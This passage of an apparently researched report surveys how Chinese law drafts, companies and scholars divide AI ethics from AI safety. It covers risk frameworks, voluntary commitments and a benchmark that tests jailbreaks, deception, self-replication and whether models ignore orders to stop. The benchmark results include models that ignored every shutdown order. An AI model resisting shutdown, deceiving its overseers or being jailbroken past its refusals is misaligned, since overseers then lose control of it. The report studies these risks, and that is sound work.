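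Under the Scholars' Proposal, the model company must complete the Article 42 assessment before releasing its model, and the recruitment firm must do the same for its tool. If officials decide that the model is large enough to be critical AI, the company must register within seven working days of their notice. It then needs the 安全 unit, the yearly assessment and the emergency plan. If the model also counts as general AI, the company must align it with human values and report the test results.

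The accountant's position is weaker than the list in Article 32 suggests. The list includes age, but the article covers the equality of "users", whom Article 94 defines as the people and organisations that use the service, in this case the employer. Article 37 protects workers from dismissal by AI alone and from illegally long hours, but she was never hired. Article 35 is more useful because it covers anyone whose interests an AI system may significantly affect. She can ask for an explanation, refuse a decision made solely by AI and demand a new one with a human involved. Her request goes to the provider of the AI, probably the recruitment firm, even though the employer turned her down. If the provider refuses, Article 40 lets her sue.

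She might also win damages. Article 90 puts liability first on those who built, supplied or used the derived tool. The model company shares liability only if it knew, or should have known, that they were breaking the law and did nothing. If the AI is classed as critical, its provider must prove that it was not at fault (Article 85). For serious violations, Article 82 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

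Unnamed "relevant departments" would each handle enforcement in their own field. Under the present division of work, the CAC would probably supervise the model and the labour authorities the hiring, with the coordinating body settling disputes between them.

Under the Model Law, the company would first check the negative list. If powerful general models are on it, the company would need a licence before proceeding; otherwise it would register. Recruitment might be on the list even if the model isn't, in which case the recruitment firm would need the licence. Ethics review would continue after release, so reviewers could look at how the tool treats older applicants in practice. An engineer who noticed and reported the pattern would have legal protection. The accountant could rely on the clauses on users' rights if they cover people who never chose to use the system. However, the safe harbour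 might help the company if nobody can establish which firm's software caused the rejection. The dedicated regulator would deal with both the model and the hiring.

The Scholars' Proposal ties most of the duties that a safety researcher would look for to the model's size, and most of those that an ethicist would look for to the effect on a person. But the drafters expected one company to carry out both kinds of duty in a single assessment, and neither team proposed separate regulators for ethics and safety.

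### What the drafters disagree about

The drafts differ most on how much permission a company needs and from whom. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Proposal as flexible and tiered. At least four of the five authors share names with drafters of Model Law 3.0. They wrote before that version came out and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how restrictive their own side's draft was.

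The two drafts differ in degree. The Scholars' Proposal has eighteen articles on promoting AI, including cheaper computing power and tax credits, and Article 24 lets developers train on copyrighted work without permission or payment in many cases, provided they mark the source. Zhang argued in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) that the law should aim to promote development, be human-centred in design, and set out general provisions that legislators can fill in later. The CASS team also added help for small firms and the safe harbour to its stricter draft.

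The teams argue on friendly terms. In 2024 a Beihang University journal printed a joint symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, in which Zhou Hui appeared alongside six of the seven people who wrote the Scholars' Proposal. The editors wrote that most scholars now favoured faster legislation, but that there was still serious disagreement about its aims, structure and rules. The symposium opens with the claim that the law's core aim is to give equal weight to 安全 and development.

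Other legal scholars divide along the same line. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, describes a debate stuck between efficiency, 安全 and innovation, and proposes trust as the aim that could reconcile them. Ethics is not among the three. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, warn that 泛安全化, or treating everything as a 安全 problem, could hurt innovation. Fan Mingzhi, a professor at Zhang Linghan's university, complained to Legal Daily of "kitchen-knife fear", in which people dwell on what a criminal might do with a knife and forget about cooking. He considers failing to develop the greatest risk.

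*中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticizes a public "risk anxiety" that leads people to demand early, strict and comprehensive rules. This anxiety covers discrimination, privacy, unclear responsibility and lost jobs, as well as the more distant fear that AI will come to dominate humans. The essay argues that these risks belong to different stages of the technology, and that legislators shouldn't treat them as if they had all arrived at once. It treats people who worry about biased algorithms and people who worry about runaway machines as a single side that wants more regulation.

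Some experts doubt that China needs a general AI law yet. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026) excerpts an interview in which Zhi Zhenfeng of the CASS law institute and Dai Xin of Peking University favor rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. Zhi works at the academy that produced the Model Law, so institutional loyalty doesn't explain the experts' positions very well. In an interview that Fudan University published, another expert warned that a hurried law might fall behind the technology.

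This is good evidence of how lawyers divide, but not of how anyone else does. Lawyers are professionally concerned with which legal instrument to use, and licensing raises much the same legal problems whether the danger is a biased hiring tool or a bioweapon. The official pairing of development with 安全 also gives them a ready-made axis to argue along. Computer scientists competing for research grants might divide quite differently.

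### The national law in late 2026

China still has no general AI law. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500. In April 2026, Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the congress's Legislative Affairs Commission, set out priorities for the law. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) interprets them as a tailored approach that largely continues earlier thinking. At the end of July, IT Home reported in a headline that the National Development and Reform Commission would speed up the AI Law, but the remarks it reported from the commission's spokesman were about monitoring risks and cushioning the effects on jobs and incomes.

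The legislature has moved more slowly. In August, lawmakers took up bills including a revised road traffic law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, but Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions no general AI law among them. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Standing Committee adopted laws on subjects from Antarctica to water and ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it mentions no AI law either. Lawmakers can work fast once they have a bill, as they did with the law against cross-border corruption, which they first took up in late August and passed at their next session. The timing of an AI law may therefore depend mostly on when a draft reaches them.

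Shenzhen and Shanghai passed their own AI regulations in 2022, and at least eight more cities and provinces were working on theirs by October 2026, according to *AI立法地方探路* (Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling, 2026), an article in Xinhua's magazine *Liaowang*. The new drafts combine 安全 assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labelling in single texts. Jiangsu's would make providers explain algorithmic decisions to the people affected in fields such as healthcare, finance and justice. Hangzhou's would target companies that use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. The *Liaowang* reporters justify Jiangsu's rule partly by citing recent cases in which AI agents behaved in untrustworthy ways during training, using a typical safety worry to support a right that the English-speaking ethics camp has long wanted.

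Without an official national draft, nobody can check how much of the scholars' work the legislature will adopt. The closest thing so far is the AI article that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, which contains neither a licensing system nor a category of critical AI. The local drafts resemble the Scholars' Proposal in places, for example on explanations, controlled trials and the grading of risks. But Shenzhen and Shanghai were already grading AI by risk before either group of scholars had published anything, so the resemblance may come from a common source. Still, some of the Model Law's drafters advise the government on AI legislation, and the *Liaowang* reporters asked Zhang Linghan and a colleague from her institute to explain what the local laws might mean for the national one.

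## Company ethics committees and safety commitments

China has no general AI law yet, so its companies largely decide for themselves who handles ethics and who handles 安全. Their choices are useful evidence of whether the two fields are separate, because a company has to place each specialist it hires in a department. But companies publish little about their internal decisions, so outsiders mostly rely on public commitments, products and a few reports from CAICT.

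### Committees and departments

In its 2024 *人工智能风险治理报告*, CAICT says that several technology companies have set up ethics committees and published codes of ethics to encourage reviews of their AI products, but it doesn't name the companies. In its January 2026 study of AI 安全, it names Tencent and Alibaba as having bodies for AI safety governance. It covers both in one sentence and doesn't say when the companies created these bodies, who sits on them, what they can forbid or whether either has ever stopped a product. Tencent and Alibaba both helped with the study, so CAICT could presumably have asked them for these details. The same passage has more detail on two American companies, including IBM, which has an office that combines specialists in privacy, law, computing and security.

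CAICT writes that in large companies, AI 安全 usually belongs to one business department, although managing an AI system also involves the research, computing and legal staff. As a result, it says, 小部门难以撬动大集团, "a small department can hardly move a big group". It also doubts that companies alone can handle ethical problems such as lost jobs and emotional dependence.

ByteDance seems to have tried to give the work more weight. In August 2026 the company put a new department for AI data and safety on the same level as Douyin, its Chinese video app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department grew out of a data team, and the duties TechNode describes are mostly finding, generating, cleaning and assessing training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. "Safety" in a unit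 like this is closer to data management and content moderation than to the work of university ethicists or researchers who study loss of control.

CAICT's two reports give examples of what other companies do.

| Company | Practice | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Checks personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property throughout a product's life | Legal compliance |
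| Tencent | Scans the software beneath AI systems for known weaknesses | Cyberattacks |
| Baidu | Detects deepfakes and hides watermarks in generated images | Fraud and disputed authorship |
| SenseTime | Offers a set of governance tools covering data, training and deployment | Risks of generative AI in general |
| Ant Group | Screens conversations with an AI assistant by intent, emotion and topic | Harmful or forbidden answers |

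Most of this is content control, privacy and cybersecurity, and none of it specifically addresses loss of control. Some companies do study that problem, though apparently in their research laboratories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that in January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a method for supervising a model more capable than its supervisor. They had two strong models debate each other, which helped a weaker model learn to supervise. *AI Safety in China #20* reports that later that year, Alibaba described its alignment work, red teaming (having experts attack a model to find its weaknesses) and content screening in a single report.

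Safety and ethics work seems to be spread over several units in a large company. Content, data and cybersecurity are handled in closely related units, and frontier research is done elsewhere. The ethics committees are the hardest to place, since a committee may consist of the same managers who run the other units.

### Six promises, then seven

In December 2024, 17 companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that MIIT guides and CAICT helps to run, organised the signing. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, SenseTime, ByteDance's cloud business, DeepSeek and Zhipu, a start-up now called Z.ai. In the English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), they made six promises:

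1. Organisation. Name a person responsible for AI 安全, set up specialist teams, define "realistic" risk baselines, and take suitable precautions with open-source projects.
2. Testing. Have experts attack each model before its release or update, and check how reliable large models are in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
3. Data. Look for poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, and stop models from leaking private information or business secrets.
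4. Infrastructure. Monitor hardware and software, simulate attacks on them, and prepare a response to incidents.
5. Transparency. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Frontier research. Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

The word "ethics" doesn't appear in any of the six promises, but the sixth lists discrimination and uncontrollable machines in one clause, as subjects for the same research programme.

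That clause lasted seven months. In July 2025 CAICT and several partners launched a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association. In the bilingual text that the security news site Secrss republished, the sixth promise no longer mentions bias, discrimination or uncontrollable elements. It now commits companies to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent such abuse in high-risk situations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper by researchers in China, Britain and the United States, treats this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. A new seventh promise covers international cooperation, public education and skills training. The drafters dropped a typical "ethics" concern and a typical "safety" concern together, so the revision does not clearly favor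 either side.

CAICT followed up on the original promises by asking the signatories for details of their safety teams and test data by March 2025. According to Concordia AI, it also pointed them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. In July, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, such as the structure of their safety teams, their red-teaming methods and their emergency plans. They disclosed fewer than three practices each on average, though the commitments contain six promises. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories. Concordia AI reports that 13 companies have also signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents.

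The Chinese commitments resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from several continents made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models among them, although the organisers had approached others. Three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments by early 2025. Singer thinks these commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones because the two texts share so much language. Both sets of signatories promise red teaming, more openness about what their models can do, and internal structures for managing risk.

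The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ mainly in what happens when a model is too dangerous. At Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The Chinese signatories promised "baselines" but did not commit to a point at which they would stop. Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese commitments went further than Seoul's on data, infrastructure and open-source models.

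The Chinese text is voluntary but has institutional weight that the Seoul text lacks. Singer notes that the alliance's working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which later formed the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore sign partly to influence the next regulation or prepare for it.

The alliance's testing programme also combines safety and ethics. Since 2024, CAICT and more than 30 other organisations have run a benchmark called the AI Safety Benchmark in English. It has over a million test items under three headings: legal and political "bottom lines and red lines", data security, and social ethics. A company that submits a model gets a safety evaluation that includes ethics, whether or not its own staff would group the two together.

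### Yellow and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, includes a stopping point, which the industry commitments lack. Now in its second version, the framework is a voluntary model for developers to adopt. It covers four types of risk from general-purpose AI: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks.

A red line marks an outcome that the two organisations consider unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposes basic testing for models below it and stricter safeguards for those above it. (The title refers to a graph on which safety rises as fast as capability.) Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the lines to define three zones. Developers can release a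 green model routinely and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend development, deployment or both for a red model.

For example, a model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Before training, the developers estimate the model's capability from its planned size. Before release, they give it standard tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. They also consider who might want to misuse the model and in what setting people will use it. The same test score is less worrying in a hospital system with screened users than in a model that anyone can download. The developers continue to monitor the model after release.

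This last step is a problem for Chinese developers, since many of their best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter them. The developer can't see what users do with such a model, and can't take it back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to open-weight models. Concordia AI and Z.ai, a leading developer, wrote it together. They keep the red and yellow lines but want testers to raise the alarm earlier, because safeguards that depend on controlling access no longer work. They also add a fourth consideration, how well society could withstand the harm.

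Tse and colleagues list red lines in four areas: cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Discrimination and lost jobs are not among them. Of all the Chinese documents on 安全, this framework is the closest to what the English-speaking safety camp would write, and it is good evidence that China has a specialism in frontier risk. But Tse and colleagues don't treat the other subjects as a distraction. In the open-weight version, they warn that biases in a popular model will spread to all the products other companies build on it, and they leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse.

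In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory tested recent frontier models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. All the models were in the green and yellow zones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026. Concordia AI's separate monitoring has been less reassuring. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices measure risk differently from the laboratory's zones, so this doesn't mean that the models had crossed a red line.

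In November 2025 the state-linked tester CAICT published tests of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two of them high-risk. One concern was how often a person without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. But concern about misuse doesn't always extend to loss of control. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave that risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

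### What developers have changed

Moonshot, which was not among the 17 original signatories, is the clearest case of a Chinese company giving something up for safety. In October 2026 the Beijing start-up released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it planned to offer as an open-weight model. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced the change amid growing fears that autonomous AI would make hacking easier.

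The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, lowering its score from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so this cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot could no longer filter requests or block users after it published the weights in early November, so training was its best opportunity to limit what the model could do. Its willingness to accept a measurable loss of ability there suggests that it wanted more than publicity, which it could have sought with a statement of principles.

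Evidence from other developers is thinner. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it didn't publish the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests were sound, or what DeepSeek would have done if a model had failed.

### Compliance and publicity

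A sceptic would say that companies set up ethics committees because the ethics review rules require them for sensitive research, and sign commitments because a ministry's think tank asks them to. The record on disclosure supports this view. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and nine of those 31 had results published at or before launch. Six or seven of the nine companies had signed the 2024 commitments, directly or through a subsidiary, which included a promise to tell the public about their models' limits and risks.

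The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, before chatbots were common and before any company had signed safety commitments, and the 857 releases must include many minor ones. The companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. Still, nine sets of published results by launch day is a small number.

Some American AI companies also disclose little about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind the top three companies, in the same tier as the American companies xAI and Meta. The institute found major gaps across this tier in published risk assessments, safety frameworks and arrangements such as whistleblowing policies. It also noted that Z.ai was working on a plan for existential risk, which a company concerned only with Chinese regulations would not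 need.

Compliance can also change products. In the summer of 2026 Alibaba took the agent features of its Qwen chatbot offline until it could work out how to comply with new rules on AI that imitates people. ByteDance then did the same with Doubao, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). These are the most visible product withdrawals found for this report, and a binding regulation caused them. If an ethics committee's main job is to keep its company within such rules, it may affect products a good deal even when none of its members have strong views about ethics.

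There is no comparable public case of a committee at Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime or Ant Group refusing a project that the law would have allowed. This is weak evidence that such refusals never happen, because a company has little reason to publicize a product that its own experts thought unethical, and an early objection may lead engineers to redesign the product.

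## Scholars who work on both ethics and catastrophic risk

Several of the best-known Chinese scholars have both drafted principles on fairness and signed warnings about catastrophe. Such overlap between safety and ethics is easier to check at universities than at companies, because professors list their posts and publications openly, while companies rarely disclose who sits on their ethics committees.

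### Zeng Yi

The clearest case is Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He helped write the Beijing AI Principles as head of the research centre for AI ethics and safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which issued them in May 2019 with universities, institutes and companies. The fifteen principles cover research, use and governance. One is that developers should make systems as fair as possible and reduce discrimination. Another is to be cautious about applications that could have a huge effect on employment. The last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

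Zeng has since run a centre for AI ethics and governance and a centre for "long-term AI". The two centres surveyed Chinese opinion on the pause letter in 2023. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in 2025. Abroad, he appears mostly as a safety expert. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) record in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that he warned the UN Security Council of possible extinction and served on an expert panel for the first International AI Safety Report. He also signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At home, he sits on the national expert committee that Xue Lan chairs.

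Zeng's interest in safety predates the later fashion for it. The centre he headed in 2019 already had "safety" in its name, and that year's Beijing principles included superintelligence, more than three years before ChatGPT. He may still name his centres partly to suit the times, since the newest one, which opened after Britain and the United States had set up safety institutes, no longer has "ethics" in its title.

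### ForesightSafety Bench

The best evidence of how Zeng fits the subjects together is a set of tests for language models that his group released in February 2026. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, divide the risks of AI into 94 types under 20 headings, in three tiers:

- Fundamental safety has seven headings: privacy, illegal use, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, sexual content and minors, and the risky autonomy of agents.
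- Extended safety has five: robots, AI in scientific research, social behaviour such as flattery and deception, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks.
- Industrial safety has eight, one for each field of use, including healthcare, finance, government and employment.

The existential heading covers power-seeking, self-replication, autonomous weapons and help with weapons of mass destruction. It also covers "loss of human agency", meaning that people rely on AI so heavily that they stop thinking and deciding for themselves. English speakers would usually call that an ethics issue.

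The researchers tested 22 models. For several headings, they asked each question plainly and then again with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Software did most of the scoring. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for six of the models, so lower is better.

| Model | Harmful content, asked plainly | Harmful content, with jailbreaks | Ignoring an order to stop | Unsafe robot tasks | Catastrophic and existential scenarios |
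|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 69.4 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2 | 64.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 33.1 | 82 | 12.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 33 | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 100 | 65.5 | 36.7 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 17 | 68.2 | 67.5 |

Almost every model refused plain requests for harmful content, but results were much worse on the newer dangers. Seventeen of the 22 models gave unsafe responses more than 80% of the time on loss of human agency. GPT-5.2 ignored every order to stop, yet it was the safest model with robots, at 9%.

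Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had years to train models against familiar harms but little time to address new ones. They also see a trade-off between reasoning ability and safety, citing DeepSeek's Speciale version, which was tuned for long reasoning and did far worse than the base model on harmful content. But Speciale did better than the base model in the catastrophic scenarios, which complicates that account.

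Zeng's group tests both subjects in one benchmark but finds that the tests measure rather different things. A model's score on hate speech or privacy does little to predict how it will behave when someone tries to switch it off. This gives some support to people who think fairness and loss of control need separate specialists, though it gives those specialists no reason to oppose each other.

The figures need to be read with care, partly because newer models have replaced most of those tested. The existential tests use written scenarios and written answers, so they measure stated rather than actual behavior. An old version of GPT-4o, itself one of the models tested, judged those answers. For "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising work too hard for people to check, the team used a standard set of very difficult science questions, which probably measures knowledge as much as anything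 else.

### Two policy scholars and a lawyer

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, has worked on both ethics and catastrophic risk. His committee wrote the national AI principles of 2019 and the ethical norms of 2021. He also signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In 2024 he co-wrote an article in *Science* with many others that warned of large-scale misuse and an "irreversible loss of human control". He led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good.

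Singer and colleagues, who study frontier risk, say that concern about catastrophe first featured significantly in Chinese policy in an ethics document, the 2021 norms. They cite the document's demand that AI always remain under human control.

Liang Zheng, Xue's deputy at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, also comes from science and technology policy. His career, and in part Xue's, is weaker evidence that the safety and ethics communities overlap. A policy scholar whose job is to comment on each new AI rule will write about every risk in the rules, whatever he privately thinks of it.

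Zhang Linghan, a lawyer, became known for her work on the power that algorithms give to platforms, a standard topic for the English-speaking ethics camp. She later served with Zeng on the UN's advisory body on AI and led the scholars' draft law, which covers both discrimination and value alignment. A lawyer can draft a clause on alignment without believing that catastrophe is at all likely. But her career shows that someone known for work on algorithmic power can take up alignment without seeming to change sides.

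### The Fudan report on superintelligence

Philosophers of technology are freer than lawyers to ignore the government's agenda. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University published on the principles of AI ethics in 2020. In 2025 he and other philosophers published a report on superintelligence, and in July 2026 his team followed it with a second, for a forum at the World AI Conference. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who works on the ethics and social effects of AI, was one of its advisers.

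Yang's team open the main argument of the Fudan report by defining AI ethics as the moral principles that people follow and the value judgments they rely on in "应对 AI 安全和风险" (responding to AI 安全 and risk). On this definition, ethics is the part of that response that concerns values, rather than a separate field alongside 安全.

One of the team's schemes places ethical problems, including bias and the risks of superintelligence, on a single scale of AI capability. Narrow systems, such as image recognition, raise problems of biased data, opaque decisions, lost privacy and unclear responsibility. General AI adds the risk that its goals diverge from human ones. With superintelligence, the problem becomes whether people can keep overall control at all.

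Another part of the report covers the questions critical philosophers ask about who owns the data and computing power, and who gains and who loses from automation. Yang's team themselves describe a public reduced to "数据劳工" (data labourers) by a few technology oligarchs. They also complain that AI ethics has given too little attention to superintelligence, whereas a reader who knows the American quarrel would expect them to call it a distraction.

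They know the safety literature well. They treat the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, as one of the two best-known reports on AI risk. (Liu and Yuan, two research assistants at the Fudan centre that co-published the ethicists' report, had already reviewed Bengio's in February in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*.) They also go through Concordia AI's risk management framework step by step, from identifying risks to setting red and yellow lines. They conclude that such methods work for ordinary AI but fail for general AI and superintelligence, because the methods assume that a risk has clear boundaries and that someone can estimate its probability. The ethicists therefore disagree with safety specialists, but they think the specialists' tools are too limited for the danger, whereas the American critics accused safety researchers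 of exaggerating it.

The deepest kind of risk in the Fudan report is 存在论风险. The term could be mistranslated as "existential risk", but it is closer to "ontological risk", a change in the way people exist, which need not involve anyone's death. Yang's team use a harm that has already happened to explain what they fear from superintelligence. Their main example is a 36-year-old American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and killed himself, and whose father has sued Google. They analyse the case with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people live inside shared "spheres". In their analysis, the chatbot had taken a partner's place in the most intimate of these spheres, though it could bear none of a partner's responsibilities.

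Their remedy is an "Ethicist AI", a reply to Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI". They describe part of the machinery in some detail:

1. The system compares its own error in predicting each word of an exchange with the error of a reference model, and adds up the differences.
2. If the total passes a threshold, the system treats the situation as one that its ethical rules don't cover, and stops.
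3. A second module looks for instructions that contradict each other, such as breaking down a door to save someone and respecting private property. It labels the contradiction "both", so that the conflict doesn't derail the rest of the reasoning.
4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides, and the system adopts the decision as a new rule.

They also borrow from alignment research in their engineering. They would take the starting values from two public collections of human preferences that alignment researchers compiled, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University.

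The first step is doubtful because prediction error is a poor measure of moral difficulty. It can be high for a harmless poem and low for a routine injustice. Yang's team give sample code and targets, such as catching at least 90% of conflicts, but no trial results. They also promise that humans will have the final say, but in a later chapter they give a superintelligence a vote equal to a person's when the rules are revised, which most safety researchers would strongly oppose.

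These philosophers' views are fairly far from the official mainstream. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The report is good evidence that Chinese ethicists can study superintelligence without leaving ethics, but it doesn't show how many want to.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

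If China has an AI safety camp with an institutional base, that base is probably Tsinghua University. When Singer and colleagues looked into the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025, it listed Tsinghua's address and telephone number as its own. They found no sign of a separate staff or budget, and its website seemed to exist only in English.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute took hold after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. At a Beijing conference the following June, several Chinese panellists responded warmly to the suggestion that China should have one. Rumours followed, and then competition, as new institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai and several websites claimed to represent China's version. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide during a speech at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".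 DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that other countries' institutes were meanwhile forming an international network without China. The Association made its public debut in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris.

The Association has eight founding institutions: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last is unlike the others because it is an industrial development body under MIIT, and Singer and colleagues wonder whether it was included to represent development interests. They say the Association's main purpose is to represent China in international talks, and its second role is to advise the government.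 Forming a coalition also meant that officials did not have to choose one of the rival institutes.

Its agenda is mostly that of the English-speaking safety camp. The founding document calls for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The new French and Indian institutes had launched without mentioning loss of control. The document also covers disinformation and help for developing countries, but it doesn't discuss discrimination or labour.

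The people are harder to classify. Singer and colleagues profile four figures behind the Association: Zeng, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. All but Yao had helped produce general principles or ethical norms for AI by 2021. Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

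AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* said the Association had leading experts but faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. The Association was still active in July 2026, mainly as a host. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes an evening the Association held that month at the World AI Conference for more than 70 Chinese and foreign guests. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and others spoke about safety benchmarks and a model for grading the maturity of an organisation's safety work.

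Yao named three major risks that evening: misuse, long-horizon loss of control, and "cognitive erosion". The third closely resembles the loss of human agency in Zeng's benchmark, and Yang's team at Fudan also worry that dependence on AI reshapes how people think. Chinese specialists in catastrophic risk seem more willing than most of their American colleagues to count the slow weakening of human judgment as a major danger. This gives them common ground with ethicists that doesn't depend on the word 安全.

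### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao also founded the International Dialogues in October 2023 with Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua. All four are computer scientists. They have met five times, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, in April 2026, London. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises the London statement. The signatories warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could within a year carry out some of the cyberattacks that now take the resources of a state. They also called for countries to act together against the misuse of AI in biology.

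The people in this circle worry about catastrophe and keep to that subject, which makes the circle a natural starting point for arguing that China has a distinct safety community. Xue's signature shows that it is open to at least one person with a long record in ethics policy. But the organisers of such meetings invite people for their interest in extreme risk, so the guest list isn't evidence of what their colleagues at home care about.

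### Those who keep mostly to one side

Other prominent scientists work on a narrower range of issues. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Logogram, covers three of the most outspoken.

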